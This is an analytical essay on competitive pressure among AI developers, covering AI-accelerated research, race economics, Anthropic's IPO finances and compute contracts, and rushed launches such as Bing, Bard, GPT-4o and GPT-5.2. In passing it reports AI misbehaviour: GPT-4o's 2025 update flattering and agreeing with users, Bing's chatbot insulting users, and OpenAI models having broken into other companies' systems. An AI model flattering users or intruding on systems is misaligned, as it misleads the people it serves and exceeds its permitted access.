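Suppose any developer doubles its research speed once its models reach a certain level, and the rival reaches this level four months after the leader. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in eight months at its old pace. Then the rival speeds up too and follows the same path. The gap in capability has doubled, but the lead is still four months. The lead stays the same length however much AI speeds up research, as long as equally capable models help both companies equally. To lengthen its lead, the leader needs an advantage that its rival doesn't also acquire four months later, such as more computing power.

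METR's data are only weak evidence that Anthropic has such an advantage. Across all developers' models, progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4, so Anthropic may be improving faster than the rest of the field. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models. OpenAI's quick reply to Fable 5.2 also suggests that Anthropic's public lead isn't growing.

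A company's internal lead could be growing without outsiders knowing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and then continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. But METR didn't study any other company as closely, so it couldn't measure Anthropic's internal lead over OpenAI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make it harder for outsiders to find out whether leads grow.

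It is uncertain whether the speed-up will continue. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the key question is whether AI that improves itself would keep accelerating without more computing power. METR's findings moderately raised his estimate of the chance that it would. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. They argue that unless the gains are exponential, competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves.

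The length of a lead also affects whether Anthropic must keep its promise to delay development, because the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July. But after OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model in eight days, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor was close. A short lead therefore frees the company from the promise even though its models have become powerful enough for the promise to matter.

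### Preemption and leapfrogging

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole modeled firms that compete for a patent by spending on research. If each firm can see the others' progress and a follower has no way past the leader, even a tiny head start can decide the race. The follower knows that the leader would respond to any burst of effort and still finish first, so it gives up. Economists call this preemption. The leader can then slow to the pace it would choose if it were alone.

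The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader, for example by working unobserved for a while or making a lucky discovery. The follower then has a reason to stay in the race, and the leader has to keep racing. In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1985 model of a similar race, a firm that is far enough behind gives up. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where progress depends partly on luck, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

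AI development looks much more like a race with leapfrogging than one that a small lead decides. Companies hide their best models, the lead changes often, and even GPT-4's long lead did not make Google or Anthropic give up. The theory of such races predicts that close competition makes a leader hurry, even if it judges its rivals perfectly. It also predicts that a leader with a secure lead will slow down, but the reason would be to save money on research. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, research in these older models of races carries no risk of a shared disaster, so the models don't cover how a leader would weigh that risk.

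### Do leaders or followers innovate more?

Josh Lerner compared such theories with evidence from the disk-drive industry in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997). He tracked how much data each manufacturer could fit on a given area of disk from 1971 to 1988. Firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to improve their drives. This contradicts the prediction that the leader works hardest and suggests that a leader may ease off even when rivals are close. However, a follower can improve by copying the leader, so counting improvements doesn't measure effort exactly.

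Mitsuru Igami's later study, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), examined why established disk-drive makers were slower than newcomers to adopt a new generation of smaller drives. The established makers had strong reasons to move first and could do so more cheaply, but they held back largely because the new drives would take sales from their old ones. This explained at least 57% of the gap in adoption between them and the newcomers.

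Research on other industries suggests the opposite. Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found in 1999 that British manufacturers with larger market shares innovated more. In a 2014 study of German companies, Dirk Czarnitzki, Federico Etro and Kornelius Kraft found that the threat of new competitors reduced the average firm's spending on research but increased the market leader's. The German study is closer to the case of an AI developer that expects new rivals. But a market leader is a firm with large sales, and it may not have the best technology.

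Google resembled the established disk-drive makers when it held back LaMDA, since a chatbot could have hurt its search business. Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to protect their old models. A disk-drive maker that waited could keep selling its existing drives for some time, while an AI developer may have only weeks before a rival offers something as good as its best model. A developer's new model will take sales from its old one, but a rival would soon have taken many of them anyway.

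## How hard do investors and the need for revenue push?

American developers have contracts for computing power that run for years, even though they may hold first place for only weeks. They need money from customers and investors to pay for these contracts, and that need could make them hurry in three ways.

Shareholders can vote out managers who move too slowly. Managers who expect to raise more money can also hurry to impress potential investors, whether or not those investors have votes. And a company that has promised fixed payments for computing power needs its revenue to grow in time to make them. Changing the voting rules would protect managers from impatient shareholders, but the company would still have to make those payments.

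### The sums involved

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to an amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue had grown 47% in three months, yet the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion accounting charge for matching donations.

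The company's commitments to pay for computers and data centers have also grown quickly. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put them at $518 billion in late September. The amended prospectus of November 2 gave $895.4 billion, and the total was $900.9 billion by the time the shares began trading on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total is conditional or can be canceled, and that some payments extend to 2045.

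Anthropic has so far spent little of its investors' money. By late October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its initial public offering (IPO) then raised $81 billion, ABC News reported, though *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) gives a higher total.

OpenAI's figures are older and less complete. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. That is a plan, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's signed contracts.

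| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, late November 2026 | $81 billion | About $70 billion |
| Computing power | $900.9 billion promised, with some payments as late as 2045 | About $600 billion of planned spending by 2030 |
| Capital raised | $141 billion before the IPO and at least $81 billion in it | $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026 |
| Who chooses the board | A trust elects most of the directors | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors |

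### What Anthropic tells shareholders about safety

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, EconoTimes reports. The company adds that its directors' duties to other people may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. As an example, it says it delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft.

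Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a disaster (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Warning investors that safety might cost revenue helps executives who want to be careful. American shareholders can sue a company that misled them, but someone who read the warning before buying shares would have little basis for such a claim if safety did reduce revenue. The warnings don't oblige Anthropic to give up any revenue, though. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He reads Anthropic as telling investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI, that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed, and that any limits on the pace of development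 have to apply to the whole industry.

### Can shareholders force the pace?

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't vote through a faster schedule, even if they all agree. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes the majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

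Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects them legally if they choose an expensive delay. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thought the company was moving too fast could not. Mowshowitz points out that the trust also has limits, since the founders and employees can overrule it together, and many employees own shares.

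So the threat of dismissal by shareholders can't explain Anthropic's pace, which doubled before the company had any public shareholders. It explains little elsewhere in the industry either. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Shareholders who can't win a vote can still put pressure on a company by selling, because a low share price makes it expensive to raise money and leaves employees who hold shares poorer. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff costs by a fifth and spend less on the metaverse. Days later Meta reported poor results, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value in one day. Within two weeks Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people, 13% of the workforce, though nobody could have outvoted him. Anthropic could face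 this kind of pressure, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its public benefit status might lead some investors to value the shares less.

OpenAI's investors had even less formal power in November 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. It offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not dismissed him over a particular delay or release, so the episode is weak evidence about pressure for speed. But it shows that a board with full legal control may be unable to use it against investors and employees.

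### Did Anthropic wait until it had the money?

Prospective investors have more influence than existing ones. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep producing better models to justify the valuations at which they hoped to go public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in his September essay that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, though he also said that Anthropic had tried to put prudence ahead of profit.

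Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's safety promises with its valuation to try to show the effect of investor pressure. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, the company promised to pause if its models outran its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, after investors had valued it at $380 billion. The comparison is suggestive, but Anthropic's rivals, its user base and nearly everything else about the company also grew in those years. The dates don't help the argument much either, because investors had already agreed to pay while the old promise was in force. Anthropic announced the $380 billion valuation, and $30 billion of new money, 12 days before it published the weaker policy.

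The delay to pretraining looks like a better test. Anthropic announced it on November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading in the largest IPO on record. If the company had been rushing because it needed to raise money, one would expect a delay soon after the IPO.

However, Anthropic had already told buyers about a delay in its prospectus. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported on October 26, more than three weeks before the first day of trading, that the company had disclosed a delay of over a month in training a new model. The reason it gave, protecting the weights, was also one of Amodei's main reasons in November, so this may well be the same delay. If not, Anthropic had slowed its training even earlier. Either way, the company was willing to tell investors about a training delay while asking them for money, although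 it also had a legal reason to do so, since buyers could have sued if it had hidden an important delay.

Before the IPO, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and its operations were close to breaking even, so it could have paid for a six-week delay without selling any shares.

OpenAI provides a harder test because it slowed down before its IPO. It paused some of its training in August and again in September, when Mills reported that it was preparing to go public. The upcoming IPO should have made it especially keen to look fast, but its models had just broken into other companies' systems, and investors might have worried more if it had carried on. The need to raise money doesn't always prevent a pause, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have slowed down without a public accident.

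### How the market took the news

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on November 30, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, ABC News reported. The company had just postponed its next product, so a fall would have been understandable. Did investors reward it for being careful?

Investors probably weren't rewarding Anthropic for its caution, or at least the rise in its share price is poor evidence that they were. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew that safety work had delayed a training run, so part of the news was old. Nolan also describes rumors over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and Anthropic published new results on cryptography that Monday, so investors may have been buying shares in a company that seemed to have a remarkable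 unreleased model. OpenAI's announcement of a similar step that day also made it less likely that Anthropic would fall behind. More than half of the day's gain came after the opening.

The wider market matters too. A German report, *Aufgrund von Sicherheitsbedenken verschiebt Anthropic den Start des Vortrainings* (2026), says the delay came when enthusiasm had returned to the stock market. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) notes that investors widely treat Anthropic's shares as a stand-in for AI companies, so the price moves with sentiment about the whole sector. Dina reports that the shares had fallen more than 10% on their second day as investors sold AI stocks generally.

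Economists who study such reactions first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from its movement on the day of the news. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before November 30, too few for a useful estimate. We can safely conclude only that a six-week delay didn't make the shares collapse. Executives at other companies may still find that reassuring if they had avoided delays for fear of a collapse.

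### Bills for computing power

AI developers can satisfy shareholders more easily than suppliers of computing power, who expect payment whether or not the next model is ready. If a delay holds back revenue, the company has to use its savings, raise more money or renegotiate its contracts.

Anthropic can afford a six-week delay, since it has roughly $200 billion in the bank. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If revenue would otherwise keep rising by that amount each quarter, and the delay pushed all of this growth back by six weeks, Anthropic would take in about $2.5 billion less in each later quarter, or $10 billion a year. The true cost is probably lower, because the company can keep selling and improving its existing models during the delay.

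On the same assumptions, a year's delay would reduce the company's revenue by $21.6 billion each quarter, or about $86 billion a year, which is more than its annualized revenue in November. So the contracts do little to explain why a company wouldn't wait six weeks, but they could make it very reluctant to wait for years, which some researchers think safety requires.

How reluctant Anthropic would be to slow down depends on when its payments fall due. If it spread $895.4 billion evenly over the 19 years to 2045, it would pay $47 billion a year, well within its present revenue, though it has other costs. If most of the payments fell in the next eight years, they would average up to $112 billion a year, and revenue would have to grow considerably. Much of the bill probably comes early, because computer chips go out of date in a few years.

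Renting computing power for short periods leaves a developer free to cut back later, but Anthropic says it pays significantly more for short-term computing power than for what it buys under multi-year contracts. A company that thinks it may want to slow down in 2028 therefore has to pay extra in 2026 to keep that option, while a rival that expects to keep going gets the cheaper contract. By the time the danger is clear, the company may no longer be able to afford to slow down.

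Delaying a training run doesn't necessarily waste the machines, though. Anthropic has been so short of computing power that it paid high prices for extra capacity, so if it postponed a run, it could use some of the freed machines to serve customers or do alignment research. This makes delaying pretraining less expensive than delaying a release, at least until the company runs out of customers for its older models.

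The contracts show what Anthropic expected to do when it signed them. Amodei has defended the spending by saying it predated his call for pacing, but that is true of only part of it, because the reported total has grown by more than $380 billion since late September. Some of the newer deals were no doubt under negotiation before he published his essay, but a company that expected to slow down for long would have had reason to sign fewer of them.

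### Google can pay for AI with other profits

Google is a useful comparison because it doesn't need outside investors to pay for its AI research. Alphabet, long one of the world's most profitable companies, earned a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. It spent about $91 billion that year on buildings and equipment, largely for computing, which it could pay for with cash from its business. If the need for funding were the main reason for haste, Google should be the least hurried of the leading developers.

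Google was content to hold back LaMDA, but it hurried to release Bard after ChatGPT succeeded. Its founders had the same votes as before and the company was still earning large profits, so a new competitor can explain the change, but shareholder control and a lack of cash can't. In March 2025 Google also gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the strongest model on general sale, about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety.

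Investors watch Google closely. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% on February 8, 2023, a loss of about $100 billion, after people noticed that Bard had made a factual mistake in an advertisement. It is hard to say whether this gave the company more reason to test its products or to release them faster, because shareholders may have been punishing it for rushing Bard or for seeming to be behind Microsoft and OpenAI.

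### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

AI has produced too few cases to measure how much financial pressure reduces safety. Workplace injuries are much easier to count, and accounting and finance researchers have compared them with companies' financial records.

Companies that fall short of stock analysts' profit forecasts often see their share prices drop. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) uses injury records from individual American workplaces to compare companies that just met or narrowly beat these forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured or fell ill each year in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second, a difference of around 12%. The companies that narrowly reached their targets also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which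 managers can cut at short notice.

Companies that beat their forecasts comfortably had fewer injuries than those that landed close to them, which fits managers cutting corners to hit a target they could only just reach. Being busy can raise both profits and accidents, but the busiest companies ought to beat their forecasts comfortably, so busyness alone would predict more injuries in that group. Companies don't land near their targets at random, though, so other differences between them could still explain the pattern.

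In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw studied how a shortage of money affects worker injuries. They found more injuries at companies with more debt. Since badly run companies may have both more debt and more accidents, Cohn and Wardlaw also looked for changes in cash unrelated to how well a company was run. For example, a 2004 law briefly cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad, from as much as 35% to about 5%. This gave some companies more cash to use in the United States, and their injury rates fell. Injury rates rose when companies' cash flow unexpectedly got worse.

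A contract for computing power resembles debt, because the company must pay however its business is doing. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that a developer with large fixed bills will cut back on safety when its revenue disappoints. They don't suggest that Anthropic is doing so now, with $200 billion in hand, but its contracts could become dangerous if its growth stalled.

A later study by Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Wardlaw, *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), helps to separate the effect of stock market pressure from that of a shortage of money. It found that injury rates fell by roughly 11% to 15% after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies, but found no such change when the companies were already private. Buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which should have raised injury rates. One explanation is that managers took better care of their workers once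 they no longer had to please the stock market every quarter. Anthropic has just moved in the opposite direction, from private ownership toward the stock market.

Executives admit to this sort of behavior. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, if their company were about to miss an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. The questions were hypothetical, but people rarely exaggerate their willingness to damage their own company.

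If the survey's findings apply to AI developers, pressure over quarterly earnings might slow the development of capabilities while making each release less safe. Training a model costs money long before the model earns any, so a company that wanted to improve this quarter's profits could postpone a training run. It could also release its finished models sooner and hire fewer people to test them. But investors who value Anthropic for its growth may care more about the next model than about this quarter's profit. Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to extend its delay, probably shortly before it reports its first annual results as a listed company.

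### When caution pays

A disaster costs money too, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, was expanding quickly when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. California suspended its permits within weeks, partly because Cruise had not been open about what happened. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. A few months of extra testing would have cost far less, if it had prevented the accident.

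Customers may also pay for safety, and liability gives a company a reason to care about people who aren't its customers. Under ordinary American law, people can sue a company that harms them by failing to take reasonable care. Caskey and Ozel found that earnings pressure had a weaker link with injuries where insurance premiums rose more sharply with workers' claims. Managers had less to gain from causing accidents when their companies had to pay more for them.

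But an AI company may not have to pay enough in damages to make it careful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over downloading pirated books, a record for a copyright case. At its November 2026 revenue, the company takes in that much in about a week. A disaster could also cost far more than the company has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could take a precaution that removes a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society. But the developer can't lose more than its own $1 trillion, so it would pay at most $10 billion for the precaution, however strict the courts were.

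Insurance usually encourages caution, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will demand precautions or charge a risky business more. But Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe, which suggests that insurance won't help much with the worst cases. Amodei wants to keep liability, but as an addition to regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability can't make AI safe by itself, because a company's incentives don't match the harm it could do. For smaller and more frequent accidents, such as a break-in by a badly contained model, the risk of liability and a damaged reputation could still make a few extra weeks of security work a good investment.

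## Does competition for users set the release date?

A developer with large fixed costs needs customers, and a rival with a better model can take them. How much this should hurry the leading developer depends on how long customers stay. If people keep using whichever product they tried first, a lead of a few weeks could win them for years. But if they switch whenever a better model comes out, a company that releases a month late loses about a month of sales.

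### What a company gains by being first

In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, told colleagues in an email that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run "just because they got started first". *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report carried by Communications Today, quotes the email. Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. His essay on the same theme, *Fast versus Right*, adds that the error is fatal if the worry causes problems that nobody can fix later, such as losing developers to a rival. But a company can't recall dangerous instructions once a chatbot has given them to someone, so his test also supports some kinds of caution.

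Schillace relied partly on network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. These keep people on a messaging service that their friends use, but a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends use a different one. An early chatbot has to keep its users in other ways. People get into the habit of opening it, and programmers who build tools around its quirks would have to retest them before switching to another model. The most popular chatbot also gives its developer the most evidence of what people like, and reporters pay more attention to the first product of its kind than to the third.

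Defaults matter too, because many people never change them. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the preset search engine in other companies' browsers and phones. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested how much of Google's popularity depends on such settings. When they made people choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. But after they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. Most people could easily have switched before but had never tried Bing.

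Being first has often been worth less than executives expect. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced 50 kinds of product back to the first company to sell them and found that almost half of those companies had failed.

### How hard is it to switch?

Businesses rarely switch AI suppliers, even though a programmer can sometimes replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies in mid-2025 and found that 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% to 25% since late 2023. OpenAI could lose half its share while keeping most of its customers because the market was growing fast and the new spending went elsewhere.

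A release date can matter even if few customers switch suppliers. A model has typically stayed in first place for seven weeks. If 11% of customers switch in a year, roughly 1.5% switch in seven weeks. But at its growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would rise by 23% in that time. A company with the best model during those weeks is competing mainly for new spending, and some of that spending will stay with the company.

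Consumers seem to stay with a chatbot mostly out of habit. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, when Google had the stronger model. But Anthropic, with a much smaller consumer business, had passed OpenAI in revenue by November 2026.

### Bing and Bard

Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023, one day after Google announced Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google in an interview that day, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bing handled about 3% of the world's searches, so Microsoft had little to lose and much to gain from drawing users away from Google.

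Ethicists and other Microsoft employees had warned in 2022 that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, according to the Times. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also urged Microsoft to slow down because the model needed more training, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. The chatbot soon insulted users, which confirmed OpenAI's warning.

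Nadella answered that Microsoft had first done a lot of work "to build a safety harness", a remark that HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, quotes from Wired. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended testing on the public. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He had a point about rude replies, which users notice and report, but his argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because that user has no reason to report it.

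Google had held back LaMDA, but in December 2022 its leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report published in Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told her team that a fairness score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might now be enough, though child safety still required 100%. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed a message in which an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

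The next month, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. The Times' sources said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that she had added risks to the document, that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that a group of senior leaders had decided. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21. This is the best documented of the hurried launches, because two news organizations saw internal records and Gennai confirmed much of the sequence of events.

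Google's fear of losing users had some basis. Insurance Journal mentions reports that Samsung was considering making Bing the search engine on its devices. But Samsung stayed with Google. Microsoft launched six weeks before Google, yet a year later Bing's share of searches had risen by less than one percentage point.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to draw attention from the conference. The Washington Post's account of the shortened safety tests, which the Sun Journal reprinted, doesn't link the launch date to Google. The evidence for the motive is therefore anonymous sources and the timing of the launch.

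The testers may have had slightly longer than the week the Post reported, since Fortune (2024) put the testing period at nine days. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. But a member of the testing team told the Post that the team had done practice runs, booked evaluators in several cities, and agreed with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming.

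This fallback would have protected users only if the tests found problems in time. The Journal reported that staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's report, published in August, rated persuasion a borderline "medium" risk, which was low enough for release under its rules.

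Anthropic behaved differently under similar pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative* (2025) describes a message Amodei received in mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Senior safety staff feared the model could help someone create biological weapons. The full profile in Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the testers offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job."

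They took almost a week and concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Amodei, who was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round at the time, called the delay "painful". The story comes largely from him and makes him look good, but his account of the risk is specific, and the company's safety framework would have required stronger safeguards if the tests had gone badly.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* gives the model a score of 141, the same as OpenAI's o1 to the nearest point. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 29 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a week's delay took up about a fifth of the time Anthropic could have spent at or near the top. The delay didn't obviously hurt Anthropic's business, as its annualized revenue doubled in four months, reaching $2 billion by April.

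### When users prefer the worse model

Competition for users also influences what a company puts into a model. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were angry, impulsive or mistaken.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. It launched the update based on the trial users' ratings, a decision it later called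 "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout.

OpenAI doesn't mention a rival's launch, and another month of the same tests might have led to the same decision. The company was already far ahead in users. It mistakenly treated popularity as evidence of quality, and the way it trained GPT-4o suggests why that was tempting. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report on that training. OpenAI showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained the model on their choices. Early versions barely improved on science or reasoning tests, but they increased daily use of ChatGPT and did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models and vote. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

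By spring 2025, some people were becoming delusional during long conversations with the chatbot, and families later sued. Doctors disagree about to what extent the chatbot caused such illness. OpenAI made its next main model, GPT-5, less flattering. So many users complained about its colder tone that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and passed OpenAI on LM Arena. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying of competition, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." According to the account Low reprints, Altman asked in his memo for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena. He was returning to the kind of data that had made GPT-4o so agreeable, though OpenAI said it now balanced user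 feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. According to Low's source, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. The report doesn't say that those employees were worried about safety. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, denied that the code red had set the date. She said the model had been in development for many months, according to Fortune (2025), and other executives said that selected customers had tested it for several weeks.

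The two accounts are compatible, because a company can spend months building a model and still bring its release forward by a week or two. A few days before the launch, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December. If that is right, Google changed the date but had little effect on how long OpenAI spent developing the model.

The code red also slowed some of OpenAI's work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman told staff to postpone work on advertising and autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Low adds that Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. Agents are closer than a friendlier chatbot to the systems that worry safety researchers most, so competition for consumers may have briefly delayed more dangerous work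 while speeding up a release.

### Who was ahead?

| Launch | Nearest rival event | Developer's position in capability just before launch | Position in users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 7, 2023 | One day after Google announced Bard | Ahead, through OpenAI | Far behind Google in search |
| Bard, March 21, 2023 | One week after GPT-4 | Behind OpenAI | Behind ChatGPT, but far ahead in search |
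| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | One day before Google's conference | Behind Anthropic or level with it | Ahead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 | Three days before GPT-4.5 | Behind OpenAI | Far behind |
| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro | Behind Google | Ahead |

Only Microsoft had a clear advantage in capability, which came from OpenAI and which it used to compete with a much larger search engine. The other companies were trying to catch up or had just lost first place. These launches are therefore better evidence that followers hurry than that leaders do. But two of the launches came from OpenAI when it had the most popular chatbot, so a commercial lead doesn't stop a company from hurrying once a rival has a better model.

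A company that has just taken the lead can also rush to use its lead to gain users. Google had the strongest model, Gemini 3, and billions of existing users. Fortune (2025) reports that Google introduced the model across many of its products on the first day, including what Google called its fastest-ever deployment into Search.

### Proteins, exhaust tests and the 737 MAX

AI companies rarely publish enough to show whether rushed models are worse. The effect of rushing is easier to measure in structural biology, where researchers deposit the protein structures they work out in a public database that grades each one on objective measures. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this database to study competition to publish first. They estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more teams, and those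 teams finished faster and produced lower-quality work.

Competition is a more likely cause of the lower quality than any extra difficulty in working out important proteins. Hill and Stein found that the link between a structure's promise and its poor quality was much weaker among publicly funded groups whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first.

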